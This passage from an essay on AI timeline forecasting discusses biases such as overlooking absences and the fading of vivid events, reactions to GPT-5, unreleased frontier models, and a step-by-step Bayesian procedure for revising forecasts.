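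That experiment concerned learning a rule, whereas a forecaster has to weigh evidence for rival hypotheses. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013) tested how people do this in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, with 126 students in Italy. For each of two 100-card decks, the students saw how many cards carried each letter. They then learned which letters were on a card from one of the decks and which were missing, and judged which deck it came from. Under Bayes' rule, a missing letter counts as much as a present one with the same likelihood ratio.

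The present letters always pointed to one deck and the missing letters to the other. Students chose the right deck about 65% of the time when the present letters were the stronger evidence, but only about 27% of the time when the missing letters were, which is worse than guessing among the three possible answers (either deck, or equally likely). In one version, Cherubini and colleagues told students how many cards in each deck lacked each letter, but the students still relied mostly on the letters they could see.

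The effect varies a good deal between people. Rassin gave 82 students five puzzles that depended on a present symbol and five that depended on a missing one. On average, they solved 2.9 of the first kind and 2.5 of the second. About 40% did better with present symbols, but 20% did better with missing ones. Experts may also learn to look for what is missing. In a 1981 study that Cherubini and colleagues cite, physicians did not significantly underrate the absence of a symptom, although the researchers warned that absent symptoms may have coincided with important present ones.

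People notice that something is missing when they have a reference for what to expect, according to *Making Absence Visible* (2026), which gives the example of a friend who fails to arrive. Physicians have such a reference because they know which symptoms to check for. AI forecasters sometimes have one too, as when a company has promised a model by a certain month. But nobody announces that an unscheduled advance didn't happen this week, so forecasters probably overlook these absences most. The card experiments may understate how much people overlook absences, since Cherubini and colleagues listed the missing letters for their participants.

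### Floods that people forget

The evidence for the opposite error comes from real decisions. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used flood insurance records from across the United States to study how people respond to a flood. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy, and a local flood does not raise the price. Most towns have decades of flood records, and Gallagher assumed that their yearly risk stayed constant. One more flood should therefore change a well-informed homeowner's estimate of the risk only a little.

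The number of policies per person nevertheless rose by 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. The same rise and fall occurred when a town flooded again.

The decline is harder to justify than the rise. Suppose two towns have each had five floods in 50 years, and only one of them floods this year. Someone who uses the full record would estimate a yearly risk of 6/51 in the flooded town and 5/51 in the other, so the first estimate is 20% higher. If neither town floods in the next nine years, the estimates fall to 6/60 and 5/60, but the first is still 20% higher. Further floods in both towns would narrow the gap only slowly. Gallagher simulated homeowners who used the full record. They generally reacted less to a flood than real homeowners did, and their reaction faded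 more slowly.

News coverage had a similar effect. In towns that had not flooded but received the same local television stations as a flooded town, insurance rose by about a third as much as in the flooded town. It made no difference whether the flooded town was nearby or had a similar history of floods, although a flood in a similar town might seem more relevant.

Availability could explain this pattern, because a flood becomes harder to recall as years pass. Migration could also explain it. Gallagher calculated that about 5.5% of a typical county's residents moved each year. At that rate, around 40% of the people who saw a flood would have left after nine years. If newcomers ignored floods from before they arrived, insurance could rise and fall like this without anyone forgetting. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Insurance fell faster in towns with growing populations, but counties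 with more newcomers did not react more strongly to floods.

Metaculus's median date for weak AGI moved earlier after GPT-3 and then 15 years later, and this later shift has the same ambiguity. GPT-3 may have faded from forecasters' memories, they may have corrected an earlier overreaction, or different people may have been forecasting.

If flood risk is constant, a flood 20 years ago is as informative as one last year. The pace of AI progress, by contrast, can change, so it can be sensible to give older measurements of it less weight, as the earlier calculation of recency weighting showed. But that is no reason to discount what AI can already do. If an agent matched a charity's accounts in December, agents can still do so in June, even if the evening no longer feels remarkable. Insurance is also only an indirect measure of belief, because a homeowner may drop a policy to save money without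 thinking a flood has become less likely.

### The reception of GPT-5

Metaculus's median date for the harder AGI question moved 28 months later during 2025, to November 2033. Little of this shift is explained by a year passing without AGI. Suppose forecasters had given AGI a 3% chance of arriving in 2025 and a 7% chance of arriving in the 12 months after their median date. Once 2025 ended without AGI, their median would move to the date by which they had previously given AGI a 51.5% chance of arriving, which is less than three months later than the old median.

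The second half of 2025 was not a quiet period either. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, a salient launch that disappointed many people. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects reactions to it. *New Scientist* took the model's modest gains as a sign that progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called AGI overhyped.

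Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 had little to do with its abilities. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, and the launch had technical faults. GPT-5 was a family of models. A router chose which one answered each question, and users could not always tell which they had. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz argued that people had judged the quick version when they should have judged the one that reasons at length. The name also raised expectations, because GPT-4 had been such a large advance on GPT-3.

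GPT-5 was a similar advance to GPT-4 when the time between releases is taken into account. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The first gain took 34 months and the second took 29. On average, the time horizon doubled slightly faster after GPT-4, every 6.2 months compared with every 6.6 months before it.

The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 felt small partly because OpenAI had released so many models in between. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 24 points more than the original GPT-4 but only 3 points more than o3, which had come out in April 2025. Someone who had used o3 for months would have noticed much less improvement than someone who still remembered GPT-4.

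GPT-5 was also on trend. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and GPT-5 scored 20 points higher less than 14 months later, which is slightly faster than the new trend.

The same data contain a real lull after GPT-5. Over the next 15 weeks the best score rose by 0.3 points, when the trend implied about 4. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 and brought the best score almost exactly back to the trend. These scores are uncertain by a few points, so the close match is partly luck. But a forecaster who lengthened her timeline in early November because the index had stalled would have had to reverse most of that change within weeks.

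### Reasons for lengthening

A forecaster could accept all these measurements and still have good reason to lengthen her timeline, because a trend that has held so far may not continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. If the gains from reasoning models were about to run out, progress would slow even though GPT-5 was on trend.

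Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes several discoveries that suggested slower progress. Companies had trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and many people had hoped that the improvement would carry over to messier work, but it mostly didn't. Becoming much better at mathematics did not enable the models to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this result had lengthened his own timeline, because it closed off one route to very rapid progress.

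The gains also looked hard to repeat. According to Wiblin, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough computer chips to go from one minute to 100 for everyday use. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a software engineer.

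More training seemed to need at least as much computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from whether each answer was right, so it may write hundreds of pages to gain one small piece of information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this used computing power perhaps a millionth as efficiently as training a model to predict text.

Other reasons for lengthening timelines were older. AI models don't keep learning on the job as a new employee does. AI research involves much more than programming, so automating the programming might not speed up the research much. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The first model behind *AI 2027* left out this last point, and including it moved the timelines one to two years later.

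Wiblin observes that some long-standing worries "became more salient" in the second half of 2025. If a forecaster already knew an argument in January and gave it more weight in October only because people were discussing it, availability is a likely cause. But new evidence can also strengthen an old argument. A year had passed without much visible progress in AI systems' ability to learn on the job, and forecasters noticed. This suggests they can avoid the feature-positive effect, the tendency to overlook absences, when they are waiting for a particular advance.

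GPT-5 gave forecasters a reason to lengthen their timelines, even though its performance was on trend. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, well within the predicted range. Wildeford concluded that the result was strong evidence against very rapid gains from reinforcement learning, which had seemed possible after o3's early results.

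Ruling out a very fast scenario can make a median forecast later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a scenario in which AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and spreads the other 90% evenly over the following 20 years. Her median is November 2037. If GPT-5 rules out the fast scenario and changes nothing else, her median becomes the end of 2038, 13 months later. But an on-trend result is also evidence against a stall, and that evidence would make the median earlier. Wildeford left a median of 2033 unchanged.

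Some of the reasons for lengthening timelines soon looked weaker. Late in 2024, OpenAI spent $4,500 per question to reach a certain score on ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. A year later, it could reach the same score for $11 per question. By February 2026, many forecasters had shortened their timelines again. In an update that month, Wiblin added that Ord's estimate relied on limited data from early reasoning models. This doesn't show that forecasters were wrong to consider these reasons in 2025. Even then, Wiblin wasn't confident in them, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

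Forecasters therefore had real evidence for lengthening their forecasts in 2025, but we can't tell how many of the 28 added months that evidence justified. Few of them recorded how much each reason changed their forecasts, and the mood changed at the same time as the evidence.

### What companies don't release

The calculation with fast and slow worlds assumes that the forecaster hears about every advance soon after it happens. In practice she mostly hears about launches, and companies time launches for many reasons besides progress.

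Cost affects which models companies release. Sam Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model instead of GPT-5, but it lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want to use it, so it built one that was cheaper to run. Marketing affects how large each advance seems. Obsolete points out that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which would have seemed more worthy of it. The same progress would then have looked like a triumph in December 2024, followed by a modest update in August. Mowshowitz noted that competition can also delay a launch, because releasing an excellent coding model gives rivals a tool for building their own.

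A company can also release a new model that isn't a large advance. In September 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, Anthropic released new versions of its models that addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

By 2026, safety reviews had become another major cause of delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The same month, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than its best public model and that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff already used it heavily for programming.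 But Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year, so an unreleased model isn't necessarily a large advance.

The gap seems to have grown since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

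When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it already had a far more capable unreleased model. If every model waits the same time before release, launches still keep pace with internal progress, only later. A quiet period becomes misleading when the delay grows. Suppose a company finishes a major advance every three months and releases each one two months later, so the public sees a launch every three months. If a new safety review then lengthens the delay to six months, the public will wait seven months for the next launch, even though progress inside the company hasn't slowed. After those seven months, a forecaster using the formula for random advances would lower their probability of the fast world from 50% to 24%.

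Private progress sometimes becomes public before a model is released. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Outside evaluators can also reveal private progress. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic in November 2026 was higher than the company's published figure, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. A forecaster who followed only public launches would have missed this difference.

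A quiet period can even be a sign of rapid progress, because companies are more likely to hold back a dangerously capable model. Suppose the chance that companies hold back every major advance for four months is 60% in the fast world and 20% in the slow one. If they don't hold back, the chance of four months without a launch is the same as before. The overall probability of four months without a launch is then 71% in the fast world and 61% in the slow one, so the forecaster should raise her probability of the fast world from 50% to 54%. If she assumed that no launches meant no advances, she would lower it to 34%.

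## How can a forecaster correct for these effects?

A forecaster can't choose how vivid an encounter will feel or how long a lull will last, but she can decide in advance how much each should count. One procedure has five steps:

1. Before a launch, write down what the next model should be able to do.
2. While trying the model, record its failures and any help it gets.
3. Compare the result with measured trends.
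4. State which part of the forecast changes, and why.
5. Revise the forecast again on a fixed later date, and keep doing so in quiet periods.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on people who forecast AI. In other settings, researchers have studied frequent revision and training against biases. The case for the remaining steps rests on arithmetic and on a few forecasters who published their predictions and their reviews.

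### Write the prediction first

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. She expects a leading company to release a new model in spring, and she chooses a task for it: to write a grant application from a charity's files that the charity's director would send without changes. She thinks the model has an 85% chance of succeeding if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and a 64% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability of a success is:

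30% × 85% + 70% × 64% = 70.3%

She can now work out both possible updates before she has seen the model:

after a success: (30% × 85%) / 70.3% = 36%

after a failure: (30% × 15%) / 29.7% = 15%

In spring the model succeeds, and the application is so good that AGI by the end of 2029 now feels like an even bet to her. But a success could raise her probability to 50% only if she had given it a 36% chance of happening if AGI does not arrive by then, and she had written 64%. Her overall probability of success would also have had to be about 51%, rather than the 70% she gave.

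She may still have a good reason to go above 36%. Perhaps the model also found a mistake in the charity's budget, which she hadn't thought to predict, or perhaps 64% was a careless guess. Replacing that guess with 50% would put her forecast after a success at 42%, and replacing it with 80% would put it at 31%. To defend a forecast of 50%, she would need a reason other than astonishment to think her original 64% was 28 points too high.

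Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, has used written predictions in this way. In January 2026 she published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five easier tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party, about an 80% chance each, and five harder ones, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests, about 20% each. That summer, amid news of AI proving dozens of theorems, she decided that AI had clearly achieved one of the harder tasks, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal. When she went back to the prediction for *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she found the case less clear, because AI could do the mathematics but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper.

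Cotra then scored all ten predictions. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and a little ahead in games, but it was roughly on track in logistics and video, and still far from being able to organise a wedding. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A forecaster who had only followed the news about theorems could easily have put the figure higher.

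Cotra didn't automatically raise her forecasts for the automation of AI research by the same proportion. She had chosen her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Writing predictions takes an hour or two and helps only with results the forecaster thought to predict. No experiment has shown that it reduces the effect of a vivid encounter.

### Record the failures and the help

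The forecaster's prediction said nothing about help. If she had to point out two errors before the director would send the application, she needs to know how much weaker that success is. She could have divided the 85% and the 64% in advance:

| Result | Chance if AGI arrives by the end of 2029 | Chance if it doesn't | Her new probability of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | 55% | 30% | 44% |
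| Succeeds with help | 30% | 34% | 27% |
| Fails | 15% | 36% | 15% |

With these numbers, a success with help should slightly lower her probability. But a month later she may remember the finished application better than the two errors, so she should write down the help as she gives it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published this kind of record for his trials of AI agents in spring 2026. He spent an hour or two writing guidance for the large software projects, including what to pursue and how to measure it. As the agents worked, he reminded them of their priorities, pushed them to continue when they stopped too early, and told them to clean up their code. The finished software still had bugs and missing features, and the code was poor. On the hard AI research task, the agents spent most of their time on small adjustments and were often idle while experiments ran.

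Greenblatt also included a section of evidence against his own conclusion. He had seen AI systems make many foolish mistakes in research projects, and he thought their judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. Following his example takes patience because keeping a full log takes time and makes the demonstration less fun. The log also can't make up for a badly chosen task.

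### Compare the result with a trend

A single task shows little about the pace of progress, so the forecaster should next check whether the model is ahead of the trend on standard measures. Greenblatt did this with GPT-5, and he wrote down his expectations first.

About two weeks before GPT-5 launched, Greenblatt (2025) predicted in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress* that it would have a time horizon of 2.75 hours. OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. Time horizons had recently been doubling every four months, about the time between the two releases, so the trend implied 3 hours for GPT-5. He lowered this estimate a little because early reports of GPT-5 and some other recent results had been disappointing.

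He also said that a time horizon of more than 6 hours, two doublings above o3's, would show that progress in 2025 had been relatively fast, and that he would expect this to continue. A result below the trend would be strong evidence against the idea that companies could speed up progress by giving models much more practice on software tasks. He warned that a below-trend result would be harder to detect than a large jump, because the difference between 2 and 3 hours is hard to measure. He planned to reassess his timeline two to six weeks after the release.

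METR's eventual figure was 2 hours 17 minutes. One reader pointed out that it would have been 2 hours 41 minutes without some spurious failures, almost exactly what Greenblatt had predicted.

Two weeks after the launch, Greenblatt compared progress over the whole year with the trend. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress was therefore about 50% faster than its historical rate, but he had considered much faster progress quite plausible. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

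A reader asked whether one model justified so large a change, since OpenAI might have been trying to build a cheap model instead of the most impressive one. The objection has some force, but Greenblatt's reasons covered eight months of releases from several companies. A steady, fast trend also made him more confident that fast progress would continue into the 2030s, which was a reason to change his forecast in the other direction, but he thought other evidence outweighed this.

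In spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his 15% probability again, to perhaps 26% by his strictest definition of full automation. It had fallen during a disappointing summer and returned to about its original level after an exciting winter, as we would expect if moods were driving it. But he wrote down his reasons, so anyone who doubts the change can dispute the specific estimate behind it. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he now thought it was about 20 times as long.

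Comparing models with trends is becoming harder. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, its collection had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left little room to measure a more capable model. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. A forecaster can use several measures, but if they disagree, she may be tempted to choose the one that suits her impression.

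A forecaster can reduce this temptation by deciding how much weight to give each measure before the next results arrive. For example, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up coding, because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of what time horizon it would need. They acknowledge that time horizons are easier to measure.

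### Name the part of the forecast that changes

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI's time horizon must double 12 more times before AGI arrives, and that each doubling takes six months. An impressive model could change her forecast in several ways:

| What she concludes | Doublings left | Time per doubling | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 12 | 6 months | 6 years |
| AI is one doubling further along than she thought | 11 | 6 months | 5.5 years |
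| AGI needs two doublings fewer than she thought | 10 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Progress is faster than she thought | 12 | 4 months | 4 years |

An evening with an AI agent can show a forecaster that AI is more advanced than she thought. But she learns very little about how long AI capabilities take to double, because that requires comparing models over time. If she feels inclined to move her forecast two years earlier, she has to justify the change, and she may find that her evidence supports only six months.

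Greenblatt applied this reasoning to the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported with its Mythos model. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that he would move his median forecast for an Automated Coder from 4 years away to about 1.3 if this gain meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. Nearly all of that change would come from learning that AI was further along, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

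He didn't make the change, because Anthropic hadn't explained what it meant by productivity and had published almost nothing about how it surveyed its staff. His own rough estimate was that AI was as useful as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast.

Greenblatt also worked out how much a true fourfold speedup of the staff would accelerate AI progress. Researchers who work faster still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so he estimated that research would go only 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributed about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which gives:

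2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

A forecaster who heard "four times as productive" and assumed that AI progress was four times as fast would greatly overreact, even if the company's figure was correct.

Before settling on a new number, the forecaster should also write down the best reason to think it is wrong, a technique psychologists call "considering the opposite". *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reports that this technique has reduced various biases in experiments. Naming a parameter has less direct support, and it can give a false sense of precision because the forecaster's model may leave out whatever matters most.

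### Revise on a fixed date

Platformer advises that "the worst day to review a model is the day it comes out". According to its *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, within three days of GPT-5's launch OpenAI had promised to bring back an older model, raise the limits on GPT-5's reasoning and show users which model was answering them. Someone who judged GPT-5 on the first day may have judged a version that few people used a week later.

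The forecaster can still record a provisional estimate that evening, as evidence of how strongly she reacted. She should then set a date to revisit it, perhaps four weeks later, when outside evaluators may have published results. If she does this after several encounters and her estimate drifts back each time without new evidence against the model, she'll know to discount her first reactions.

She should also review her forecast every three months, even without a launch. If she checked her reasoning only after impressive releases, she would catch excessive shortening of her timeline but could miss excessive lengthening during lulls. The same arithmetic works in quiet periods. Suppose she had written down a 20% chance of no major release by the end of June if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and a 25% chance if it doesn't. If June ends without one, her probability of AGI by the end of 2029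 should fall from 30% to 26%. If AGI now feels so distant that she wants to say 15%, she would have to raise her 25% estimate to 49% to justify it.

A reader replying to Greenblatt's forecast of GPT-5 gave an example of how a lull can mislead people. In 2020, someone might reasonably have expected companies to turn language models into chatbots for the mass market. By the middle of 2022 this hadn't happened, and some well-informed people wondered whether progress was stalling, but ChatGPT came out that November.

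Written predictions also make it easier to notice what hasn't happened. Checking her list reminded Cotra that AI still wasn't organising weddings, which no headline would have reported. But regular reviews also give a forecaster more chances to react to noise.

### What researchers have tested

The best evidence on frequent revision comes from a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who answered some of its 481 questions and could change their forecasts whenever they liked. Accuracy scores ran from 0, which is perfect, to 2, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. People who made small, frequent changes scored 0.29 on average, while those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.43.

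Forecasters who made small changes did better mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction, so their success is not a reason for others to make smaller changes. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if all their changes had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes by up to 30% made the scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the scores by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones.

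At the same time, forecasts on average moved more than Augenblick and Rabin's test allows. These results are compatible, because a forecast can swing back and forth a lot and still end up too far from the right answer. A forecaster with this pattern should try to remove the swings rather than shrink every change, which would also shrink the correct ones.

Working with other people may help a forecaster correct for these effects. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarises a 2021 study by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, which found that most known ways to improve forecasts work by reducing noise. Training reduced noise a little, and working in teams reduced it a lot. A forecaster could therefore show her written predictions to a few colleagues before a launch and compare reviews with them afterwards.

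Atanasov and colleagues also report that about an hour of training made forecasters 8% to 10% more accurate over a season of nine or ten months. The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to the training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, combine several sources, and update on new information. Trained forecasters also made 12% smaller changes to their forecasts, although nobody had told them to.

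These results may not apply to AI. News about world politics usually arrives in small pieces, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ where large shifts are common, as in drug trials. Forecasting AI progress may be more like forecasting drug trials when a company releases a major model or an evaluator publishes a surprising result.

Training against particular biases has a weaker record. *Debiasing Decisions* reports medium to large effects from a single session with a computer game or a video. But when Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that had checked results at least two weeks after training, they found only 12. The benefits often lasted 8 to 12 weeks, the longest period any study checked. Only one of the studies tested whether training changed people's decisions in a different setting. It found that trained students were 19% less likely to choose the worse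 solution in a business case based on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that training to reduce cognitive biases substantially improves real-life decisions. None of the 12 studies they reviewed targeted availability. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with students. Training reduced biases by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but every trial's methods had an unclear or high risk of bias.

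Learning about biases seems to help even less, according to Korteling and colleagues, so a forecaster who has read about availability should not assume she is protected from it. Her written prediction has the advantage of staying the same however impressed she is.

### When waiting is costly

Every step of the procedure takes time, and a forecaster who waits for better evidence may act too late if progress is speeding up. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their new forecasts only five days after METR's report because they considered the subject urgent, and they asked readers to correct any mistakes.

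They argued that companies should pause or slow development. If AI overtook the best human researchers during 2027, as they expected, waiting six weeks would have used up about a tenth of the time left until the end of that year.

A fixed limit on the size of updates could have done much more harm. Suppose a forecaster never changes her probability by more than 5 points a quarter, and strong new evidence in November 2026 justifies a rise from 30% to 60%. Even if she makes the first change at once, she won't reach 60% until February 2028, by which time the event may have happened.

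She can avoid both overreaction and delay by sizing each update according to the strength of the measurement. If her uncertainty and the measurement error both roughly follow bell curves, the share of the surprise that she should accept is:

share = (her uncertainty)² / ((her uncertainty)² + (measurement error)²)

Suppose she predicts a new model's time horizon with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the result is two doublings higher than she predicted. METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to an error of roughly 0.9 doublings. The table compares this with a more precise test and a rough impression:

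| Evidence | Typical error | Share she should accept | Change in her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more precise test | 0.5 doublings | 80% | 1.6 doublings |
| A test as uncertain as METR's of Opus 4.6 | 0.9 doublings | 55% | 1.1 doublings |
| An impression from one evening | 2 doublings | 20% | 0.4 doublings |

A strong measurement can therefore justify a large change to the forecast on the day it appears, while an equally surprising impression justifies a much smaller one. The calculation assumes that the forecaster has judged the errors honestly and that the measurement isn't systematically too high or too low.

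By this standard, the AI Futures Project had good reason to make a large update. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, and its result was very unlikely under the project's earlier forecasts. But outsiders couldn't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. A forecaster in this position can publish a large change immediately, mark it as provisional, and set a date to review it.
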